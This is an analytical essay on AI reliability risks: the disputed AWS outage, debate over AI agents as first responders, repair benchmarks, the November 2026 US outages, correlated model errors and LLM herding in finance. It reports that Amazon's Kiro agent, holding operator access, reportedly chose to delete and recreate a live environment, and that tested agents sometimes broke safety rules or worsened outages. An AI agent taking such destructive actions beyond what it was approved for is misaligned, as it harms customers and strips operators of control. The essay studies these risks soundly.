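The best-known incident at a large cloud company is also the most disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Standard's account of the report, Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times's sources, quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, said that the agent had operator-level access and that no second person had to review its changes.

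Amazon called this inaccurate and blamed user error. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS bills, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said this could cause the same problem with any tool or none. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage involving AI.

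The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The agent's permissions explain how it was able to do the damage, but not why it chose such a drastic step. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted everything, but would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. In response, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which puts a person back at the approval step.

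A second dispute followed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported, again citing the Financial Times, that four serious incidents had hit Amazon's shopping site in one week, including one that lasted six hours, and that internal documents linked the problems to AI tools. Amazon answered that only one incident involved such a tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. If Amazon is right, the tool contributed to an outage without needing live access, because a person carried out its advice.

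### Tane and Hochstein on who should respond first

Software companies usually keep engineers on call, so that an alert at 3 a.m. wakes somebody up. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should answer these alerts first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Tane has a financial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it, but his reasoning is worth taking seriously.

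Tane sees alerts as a way to ration human attention. Companies set their alarms to ignore small warning signs so that they don't wake engineers too often. An agent could look at every sign, including a 3% slowdown too small to wake anyone for, and catch some failures early. Agents also now write most new code, so live systems change faster than people can investigate by hand. Tane would also have agents check every proposed change for possible harm before release. He recommends starting by giving an agent read-only access to one noisy alert, then comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

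Some companies already work partly this way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its own model as the first responder when its process for building and releasing software fails, though the article also promotes the product.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He expects some teams to take Tane's advice and the agents to fix many problems, but he worries about the ones they can't fix. He predicts that agents will try to repair a complicated fault and make it worse, and that people will join in only after several failed attempts. Those people will have to understand the original fault, the effects of each attempted repair and whatever the agents are still doing. Hochstein can imagine people fighting agents that keep trying repairs that don't work.

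Hochstein bases this on a general point about control systems. A controller that has to handle many different situations needs to be complex itself, which is why AI agents might be good at this job. But people find complex systems harder to predict, and when automation reaches a state it can't handle, people have to make sense of the automation too. He expects better models to make this problem worse, because a more capable agent won't necessarily behave more like a human colleague.

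The October outage gives Hochstein's prediction some support. Automatic failover kept removing healthy machines, and engineers switched it off almost three hours after the first detection. But they were dealing with a known function that had a known switch. An agent may act through dozens of tools, so people can stop it quickly only if someone has prepared a way to cancel all its access at once. People also make failures worse, as Knight Capital's engineers did when they spread a fault from one server to eight while trying to fix it. Hochstein's scenario therefore counts against agents only if they do this more often than people or do more damage.

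Hochstein and Tane also disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can change a live system without asking. Tane writes in one place that software should fix what it can by itself, but in another that the agent should propose a fix and the engineer should "say yes or no". The developer lexler describes a stricter version, in which agents can only read the live system and a person presses a button to apply any change. This removes most of the danger of agents working against their operators, but it does little to stop a tired engineer from approving a fix based on a wrong diagnosis that comes with convincing evidence. Both men wrote before the American outages of November 2026.

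### Tests of AI repair

In 2026, several research groups tested how well agents repair deliberately broken systems. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents had half an hour to deal with each of 90 problems on a small working copy of a cloud service. They repaired between 40% and 79% of them, depending on the agent and model. The average time ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, which is quick by human standards, although these systems are far simpler than Amazon's.

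The agents did much worse on new kinds of failure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from older tests, but only 28% of the new kinds. One of the new problems resembled AWS's collapse on a smaller scale. The researchers set a service to give up on each request after a twentieth of a second and retry up to 30 times, put it under heavy load, and then briefly slowed its processors. The retries kept the service overloaded after the processors had recovered. Agents usually found either the retry settings or the shortage of capacity, but none identified both. Clark and colleagues also noticed that agents tended to focus on the first odd thing they saw, even when it was a harmless distraction.

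These agents used models from early 2026 or before. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 3,000 attempts at 20 repair tasks. A repair counted only if the service worked under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent had changed nothing off limits. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

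Agents quickly found the right place to start, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts they made every change in the reference solution, yet 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often with a queue of old work still to clear. In most of the rest, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting it had already corrected. More reasoning time made little difference. An agent that stopped too early could have declared Amazon's outage over at 2:25 a.m., when the addresses were back but the servers' queues were just starting to back up.

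Models can also choose a bad repair after finding the cause. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), they chose an invalid action for 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents.

The results were worst when faults overlapped. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at a time, and let each agent act every two minutes. Most methods detected the trouble within about three minutes. But no AI method repaired more than 2.3% of the faults while they were active, and a fixed set of non-AI rules repaired 2.4%. As faults accumulated, the agents mostly wrote more reports and took few extra actions.

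With one of the two models, four of the nine AI methods left users at least 24% worse off than if nobody had acted, which is fairly direct evidence for the first half of Hochstein's prediction. With the other model, the same four methods improved service, so the harm isn't inevitable. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the hour very hard, removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and used cheaper models on a small budget. When they ran one of the agents with only five faults, it noticed, diagnosed and repaired about 17% of them.

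Hardly any of this evidence compares agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, DBA-Bench, a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The gap may have narrowed since, but on *DiagDBench* (2026), a different database test from November, the best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, scored only 56.24. None of the live repair tests required a person to take over a system after an agent's failed attempts, so they don't show how much longer correction would take in that case.

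## The American outages of November 2026

The AI agents that deleted live databases damaged one company at a time. In November 2026, much larger failures hit American services within a week. Microsoft's email service went down on Thursday the 12th and air traffic control on Friday the 13th. Several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, had outages early the following week. Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed in the same period.

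Some politicians and technology executives blamed AI, arguing that AI tools had found so many security flaws that organisations broke their own systems in the rush to repair them. They didn't claim that an AI system had taken a wrong action. Their explanation may be true of the banks and the NSA, but it doesn't fit the air traffic failure and fits Microsoft's poorly.

### Microsoft 365

Customers reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, through servers called network gateways. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the outage to a dormant Windows defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used, not ordinary Windows computers.

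Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, gave more detail in a public post quoted in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026). A code change in July had made many tasks compete for the same software lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them wait for the lock. Microsoft had tested the change under load on weaker servers with fewer cores, where the problem didn't appear.

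The change ran for more than three months without trouble, until three conditions coincided on 12 November. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for planned maintenance. About fifteen hours earlier, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, had moved onto the gateway that Exchange used. Demand then peaked during the American working day. Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled all three.

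When some servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others, which made those more likely to freeze too. If 100 servers share the work equally and 14 are out of service, each of the rest carries about 16% more than usual. If ten more freeze, the extra load rises to about 32%. The branching ratio therefore rises as the failure spreads. Eventually more than 80% of the servers stopped responding.

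Infoblox, a network company, tracked the outage from outside Microsoft's network through the traffic of many internet providers. Santiago and Chicago went offline first, at about 17:33 UTC, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. By 17:49, half of the 32 locations that eventually went offline had lost most of their normal traffic. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from reaching the others, but Lamanna acknowledged that the partitions did not stop this one.

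Microsoft says the failures began at 16:20 UTC, more than an hour before the collapse that Infoblox recorded. Perhaps the first failures were too small to appear in the outside data. If so, engineers had some warning, but they would have had to recognise a defect nobody knew about.

Teams and several other services got around the failure by moving to different gateways, but Exchange had no other route. Email programs and phones kept trying to reconnect. At the worst point, connection attempts were 68% above the expected level and responses were about 73% below it. The waiting traffic froze servers again as soon as they came back. Amazon's servers had failed in a similar way a year earlier. Microsoft admitted that it had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure this broad.

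Microsoft applied the eventual fix to large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half of a region. That seems sensible, since a few recovered servers would have had to handle requests from all the waiting customers. Traffic began to recover at about 11:20 UTC on the 13th. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives Microsoft's official end of the impact as 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after the start. The outage reached 74 countries, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Many customers waited somewhat less time. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026), Redmond writes that his own email started arriving again after nearly 18 hours.

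This outage is strong evidence that a failure can spread faster than people can correct it. It spread across several continents in about 15 minutes and took most of a day to repair, and the partitions that should have contained it didn't. But according to Microsoft, it spread through ordinary load-sharing software, with no AI system making the decisions.

### The air traffic ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radio communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 American centres that direct aircraft between airports. The government ordered a nationwide ground stop, which kept departing aircraft on the ground until 8:15 p.m. It was the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Lars Hanson's Newsweek article *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026).

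The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 12,462 cancelled flights but said the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that 1.5 million passengers were affected over three days.

The FAA found that roughly 1,000 connection attempts were hitting its network every four to five seconds. Modern equipment can usually handle that many, but they destabilised the agency's ageing machines. The attempts seemed to come from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

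The FAA afterwards switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). A broadcast goes to many devices at once, which may explain how equipment in one small town could disrupt control centres across the country. If so, the outage was closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade, because the centres shared a network.

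Three organisations have since argued about who was to blame. In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one telecom circuit had made the problem worse. It had asked the manufacturer of one of the routers to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the newly installed device, replied that the device had worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". It added that it did not make the router that needed new software, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

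The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House panel that the cause was a "bad installation" (ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026)). The contractor had put the router on a flawed fibre line, and Bedford was surprised that work at one remote site could flood the whole network (Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026)). On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the Senate that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely (Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026)). His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

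The companies and the administration all have a stake in how the outage is explained. L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both want to avoid blame, and the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old air traffic equipment. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Washington Post that investigators had not made a final determination (EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026)). Still, every account starts with the same planned equipment upgrade. L3Harris would have had a convenient excuse if AI had forced it to make an urgent repair, but it made no such claim in its statement.

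Like the trading pause in 2010, the ground stop worked without anyone having to understand the fault. It kept more aircraft from taking off while engineers looked for the source. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, partly because air traffic control has fallbacks, including backup radios and alternative frequencies. Scribner notes that these are less reassuring when many centres have trouble at once. Engineers were slower than the people who ordered the stop, and Duffy later complained that L3Harris had taken too long to find and contain the problem.

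### The banks and the NSA

Much less is public about the outages of the following week. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had problems, and some Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. The NSA's classified network also went down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). On 18 November, Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) still could not find a clear explanation from politicians or businesses of what exactly had happened.

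None of the organisations hit that week described its outage as an attack, and most blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. A security patch is a kind of upgrade, so a bank could truthfully blame an upgrade whether it was rushing to fix a flaw that AI had found or replacing an old server on schedule.

### The case for blaming rushed repairs

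The proposed mechanism is plausible. AI models can now find security flaws far faster than people can, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations have good reason to patch known flaws quickly. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America disclosed that it had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

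A larger number of patches could cause more outages, even if each patch were as safe as before. Suppose 50 large organisations each install every fix in the monthly update, and one installation in 10,000 causes a serious outage. The group would average slightly less than one outage a month at 170 fixes a month, and seven at 1,400. The real failure rate is unknown, and it would presumably rise if staff had less time to test each patch. Since Microsoft releases many fixes together, some of the failures might also happen within the same few days.

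Several people with access to private information have linked some of the outages to patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress the same explanation, saying that the patches had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that "some of the recent outages are a consequence of a deluge of patches".

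These statements support one another less than they seem to. Warner's office and the newspaper's sources may have been describing the same private conversations, in which case their accounts amount to one piece of evidence. Arora didn't identify the outages he meant, and his company sells security products. If the banks did say this, they had an interest in doing so, because breaking a system while protecting customers sounds much better than breaking it through carelessness. Warner's office deserves more weight on the NSA because his committee oversees the agency, but the spokesperson didn't name a patch or a flaw.

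### What the denials rule out

Administration officials have said that the outages were not connected, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. This is evidence against a single attacker and against a cascade from Microsoft to the airlines to the banks. It doesn't rule out a shared pressure, which could lead two unconnected banks to rush to install patches in the same week.

Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, challenged the Washington Sun's claim more directly in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026). It rated the claim misleading because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it, and rated the broader idea that AI-driven patching caused the whole wave unproven. Both ratings seem fair for the wave as a whole, but they are harder to apply to a single bank, because private briefings may contain details that a public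 statement leaves out.

Commentators also tended to overextend the claim to every outage that week. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call the events the first true wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI. But the causes they list begin with updates to old systems, and they attribute the ground stop to a switch from copper wires to fibre that went very badly.

Taken one at a time, the outages look quite different.

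| Outage | For the claim | Against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America and Wells Fargo | Warner's office and anonymous sources link bank outages to patches | No patch or flaw named | Supported, but only second-hand |
| JPMorgan Chase | The same statements | The bank's official explanation, according to Crosscheck | Disputed |
| NSA | The same statements, from an office with oversight of the agency | The agency's official explanation, according to Crosscheck | Disputed |
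| Microsoft 365 | The defect arrived with a software fix | The fix had run for over three months, and other conditions set off the failure | Mostly contradicted |
| Air traffic control | None | A planned upgrade, in every published version | Contradicted |
| Apple | None specific to Apple | Officials deny a connection between the outages | No real evidence |

Microsoft's outage is harder to classify than the table suggests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) describes the July change as a fix for the gateways, so a repair did introduce the defect. If that repair closed a flaw that an AI tool had found, AI would have contributed indirectly to the outage, but Microsoft's stated causes don't suggest this. The outage is also a poor example of a patch that broke a system because nobody had time to test it, since the change worked for three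 months and Microsoft did test it under load, though on the wrong machines.

### AI as a pressure and AI in control

Even if Warner's office is right about every bank, these outages would not show AI systems running critical services badly. In its account, an AI tool reported a flaw, and people decided to fix it, approved the patch and installed it. The outages would therefore not meet the first of the five conditions, that AI acts without a person approving each action. AI would have put the same pressure on many organisations, as a heatwave does on power companies without operating their equipment.

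The remedies differ too. If an AI agent were taking down a bank's systems, staff could revoke its access. But if a bank has already installed a bad patch, switching off the tool that found the flaw doesn't help, and it leaves the bank unaware of the next flaw while attackers keep looking for it. The bank needs a way to undo the patch and needs to test patches on a few machines first, as CrowdStrike began doing after its faulty update. Such tests wouldn't catch everything. Microsoft's defect did no visible harm for three months because it appeared only under heavy load.

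People in the industry disagree about how long the pressure will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't always fully test every update, but he expects the number of flaws discovered to peak and then fall as companies fix them. He compares this work to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. His forecast depends on new software adding flaws more slowly than AI tools find them, and companies are now producing software very quickly.

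Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, is more worried that human approval may not be an effective check under these conditions. An AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it. Whoever signs off on the repair gets the tool's advice but no view of the other systems that the change will affect, and may therefore have little basis for refusing it.

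The pressure could also lead banks to give AI agents control of their systems. A bank with 1,400 fixes to install and too few engineers has an obvious reason to let agents test and install them. It would then face the dangers of agents with live access to its systems, possibly at the same time as other banks using the same tools. No published account indicates that this happened in November.

### Records that would settle the dispute

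An organisation's change log should show what its staff or software altered before a failure, and when. For each bank and for the NSA, investigators would want to know whether someone had installed a security patch in the preceding hours, which flaw it fixed, whether a person or an AI tool had found that flaw, and whether removing the patch restored the service. If a service failed five minutes after a patch was installed and recovered soon after staff removed it, that would be strong evidence that the patch caused the failure.

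Patches broke systems long before AI could find flaws, so a faulty patch alone would not show that haste caused an outage. The log would also have to include the dates of the flaw's discovery and the patch's installation, and any tests the staff skipped. Investigators could then compare the time between those dates with the organisation's usual practice. The log should also record whether a person or an AI agent installed the patch, to distinguish staff rushing because AI can find flaws from an agent making the change itself.

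Seven well-known organisations had outages in about a week. Whether that is unusual depends on the normal rate of such outages, which logs from the failed systems alone can't show. If outages this serious occur independently and average two a week across the country, a week with seven or more would happen about once in four years. If they average four a week, it would happen about every nine weeks. Newspaper coverage can't establish the normal rate either, because after the first two failures reporters were probably more willing to write about a bank outage that they would have ignored in October.

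The best comparison would follow many organisations over a year or more, including those that had no trouble. If rushed repairs are to blame, outages should have risen with the number of patches, and organisations that patched fastest should have had more outages than similar ones that waited. Banks and the NSA have little reason to publish such data, but regulators could collect it from the banks in confidence, and Warner's committee could ask the NSA for its log. The air traffic records will probably come out first, through the inspector general's investigation of L3Harris, but they concern the outage with the weakest case for blaming AI.

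## Financial firms that rely on the same AI models

The banks that failed in November 2026 may have had little in common except when they failed, but banks that rely on the same AI model share its faults before anything goes wrong. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a harvest if the plants are genetically alike. In finance, hundreds of firms could misjudge the same risk at once. If they then all sold or refused to lend, they would worsen one another's losses, and a failure with a common cause would become a cascade.

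### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose 100 banks each estimate their future mortgage losses, and each estimate is typically wrong by £10 million. If the errors are unrelated, some banks guess too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancel out. But if the banks all use the same model, they may all guess too low.

Let s² be the variance of each bank's error, which is the average of its square, and let r be the correlation between any two banks' errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. When N banks add up their errors, the total has a variance of N·s² from the individual errors plus N(N − 1)·r·s² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

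s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

With 100 banks and r = 0, the variance of the banks' average error is 0.01s², and their combined error is typically about £100 million. With r = 0.6, the variance is 0.604s² and the combined error is typically about £777 million. Adding more banks hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below r·s². At r = 0.6, a million banks would average out their errors less well than two independent banks.

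It is unfair to judge AI against a correlation of zero, though, because human-run finance has shared errors too. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks relied on the same few rating agencies to judge mortgage securities. If the correlation between banks' errors were 0.4 without AI and a shared model raised it to 0.6, the combined error would be no larger as long as the model made each bank's own errors about 18% smaller. If the errors had been unrelated without AI, the model would have to make them almost eight times smaller. Whether a shared model makes the system safer therefore depends on both how much it improves each firm's decisions and how similar it makes them.

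In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden shock. In their model, firms compete to hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm may do better by choosing a more accurate algorithm, but if they all choose the same one, they can make worse hires overall because they lose the benefit of independent opinions.

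*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is less reassuring for finance, because a fund that wrongly sells a bond lowers its price for every other fund that holds it, whereas a firm that wrongly rejects an applicant doesn't make the next applicant worse.

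### How often different models make the same mistake

Firms could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how different the available models are by comparing their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

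| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages are rates of agreement, so they can't replace r in the formula. In a third test, which comes closer to measuring r, Kim's group had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared those ratings with the researchers' own. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers treated their own ratings as correct. If they misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

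Buying models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more alike their errors tended to be. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A bank using those two models to check each other would have gained almost nothing.

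Letting models vote doesn't reliably solve the problem either. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because identifying the best model required knowing the correct answers.

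Shared errors also weaken the checks that a bank might place on an AI system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods of making AI safe, but the same arithmetic applies to a bank that uses one model to approve loans and another to review the approvals. Kim's group found signs of this problem when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

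All these tests used exam questions or résumés, and nobody has published comparable error rates for the models that banks use to set prices or approve loans. Banks also give models their own data and instructions, which could make the models' errors less alike.

### A loss that more agents can't reduce

Nagaraj and Lee also calculate the risk that AI agents share when they all run on the same underlying model. Each agent's loss has two parts. One comes from bad luck specific to that agent, and the other from a common shock that hits every agent at once, such as a faulty update to the model.

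They measure danger by the average loss in the worst 5% of periods, which banks call expected shortfall. In their example, each agent loses 0.15 on average from its own bad luck, and the common shock, which has a 3% chance of happening in each period, adds a loss of 1 per agent. The average loss is therefore 0.18. With enough agents, the losses from individual bad luck average out to 0.15 per agent in every period. But the shock occurs in 3% of all periods, which make up three-fifths of the worst 5%. The average loss per agent in the worst 5% is then 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the ordinary average, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

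To lower this floor, firms need to either prevent the harm, for example by taking away an agent's power to make very large transfers, or expose fewer agents to the shock. In Nagaraj and Lee's calculation, when harm can't be undone, halving the proportion of agents exposed reduces the shared part of the floor by as much as halving the chance that an exposed agent does the harm.

Spread from agent to agent is a separate danger, and it again depends on whether the branching ratio, here called β, is above one. Nagaraj and Lee link agents at random and give each link some chance of carrying a failure. Above the threshold, a single failure can reach a large share S of all agents, where

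S = 1 − e^(−βS).

At β = 1.2, such an outbreak reaches 31% of the agents, and at β = 2 it reaches about 80%. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups limits it to 20% if the failure starts in only one place.

Agents can also spread a failure by asking one another to take harmful actions. Suppose each compromised agent passes the failure to 0.8 others on average through shared passwords and software, and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action. The failure would keep growing, because each compromised agent affects 1.2 others, but a security team that checked only the technical links would count 0.8 and expect it to die out.

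Nagaraj and Lee add time to the model with a self-exciting process, in which each action temporarily raises the rate of further actions. A large sale, for example, makes other sales more likely over the next few seconds, and each of those does the same. With several kinds of agent, the threshold depends on all the links between them. Suppose each trade prompts an average of 0.5 further trades and 0.6 payments, and each payment prompts 0.5 further payments and 0.6 trades. Trading and payments would each look stable to a regulator who examined them separately, but each action prompts an average of 1.1 others, so cascades tend to grow.

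Nagaraj and Lee prove that the floor and the threshold follow from their assumptions, but not that a common shock has a 3% chance of happening, that real agents have random links, or that financial firms are anywhere near β = 1. They chose the numbers for illustration and call estimating the real ones the central open problem. The floor is less surprising than the mathematics makes it look, since a shock that hits everybody obviously doesn't average out. The result is useful for distinguishing remedies that reduce shared risk from ones that only seem to.

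Nagaraj and Lee find that agents can fail together without sharing a model. If agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, their losses rise together even if each agent's bad luck is independent of the others', and giving them different models doesn't help. That AI agents copy one another more under stress is a conjecture, which Nagaraj and Lee say no experiment has tested.

### Danielsson and Uthemann on faster crises

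The economists Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, are more concerned with speed. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they argue that AI worsens old weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. They expect AI to make ordinary days calmer, because it absorbs small shocks well, but to make the rare bad days worse. Crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

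Their argument starts with the choice every investor faces in a crisis, whether to stay in the market or leave. Staying is profitable if most others stay. If most others leave, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. AI systems process information quickly, often from the same data, and each can do better by acting before the others.

A made-up example shows why speed alone can make a run more likely. An investor can take £100 out of a fund now. Staying pays £110 if there is no run, but only £50 if there is one and the investor can't get out in time. On average, leaving is better once the chance of a run exceeds one in six. If runs are slow enough that the investor can see one begin and still get out with £90, leaving is better only once the chance exceeds one in two. Fast competitors remove the option to wait, so a smaller risk of a run is enough to make investors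 leave. Each investor also knows that the others are doing the same calculation, which makes a run more likely still.

Technology other than AI has already made bank runs much faster. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, mostly through online banking, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. This supports the claim that faster tools lead to faster runs, but AI would be speeding up runs that are already very fast.

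Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that regulators could simply switch AI systems off in a crisis, because firms would depend on them to operate, a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevented, and the systems might anticipate it and adapt. His objection is weaker for stock exchanges, which can pause trading without switching off any AI systems, and much stronger for lending, deposits and payments, which don't pass through a single exchange. A government can close every bank, as the American government did in March 1933, but depositors then can't withdraw their money.

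Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to use AI themselves, with direct links to private firms' systems and emergency lending that starts automatically. That would bring the response closer to the speed of the crisis, but firms that can count on automatic loans have less reason to keep enough cash of their own.

### Language models that didn't follow the herd

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, the co-author of the work on shared faults. Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd, that is, ignore their own information and copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset.

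The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Traders say in advance what they would do after a favorable hint and after an unfavorable one, so the researchers can tell whether the hint affects their decisions. In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the hint is always best. In the other, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying earlier traders is sometimes better.

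Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

| Share of decisions | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint fully, when herding never pays | 46% | 61% |
| Herded, when herding never pays | 5% | 0% |
| Followed the hint fully, when herding can pay | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, when herding can pay | 6% | 0% |

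In principle, less herding should mean fewer bubbles and panics. In simulated markets based on these results, prices moved towards the asset's true value faster with AI traders than with people alone, at least when herding was never profitable.

The models mostly avoided herding because they failed to take the earlier trades into account, which makes the result less encouraging. In one case, four of the six previous decisions had been to buy, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset would be worth 30 if it received a bad hint, so it would sell. Taking the earlier purchases into account, the asset was worth 83. In a market made up of such traders, all of them would make the same mistake without copying anyone.

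The experiment also gave each trader a separate hint, but firms in a monoculture may lose that independence. If a hundred firms used the same model to read the same news, they could all sell at once without herding in this sense. Hansen and Lee say that monoculture wasn't the focus of their work.

A firm would probably also train its models. When the researchers told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version of the game where herding could be profitable, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. In simulations with these models, the typical price error shrank faster than with the other traders, but occasionally a wrong early hint started a cascade that left the price almost as wrong as it could be. This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's account of calm days and worse extremes, though a simulation of a simple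 game is weak evidence for it.

In a more worrying variation, Hansen and Lee (2026) used red for the good hint and green for the bad one, and explained this clearly. In a quarter of decisions, the models then mistakenly bought on bad news and sold on good. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. The other three models in the market limited the damage, and if every trader had used Claude 3.5, every decision would have been wrong. The result also suggests that better models may remove this particular weakness. All four models are now old, and firms today would use much more capable ones.

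### Simulated markets and runs

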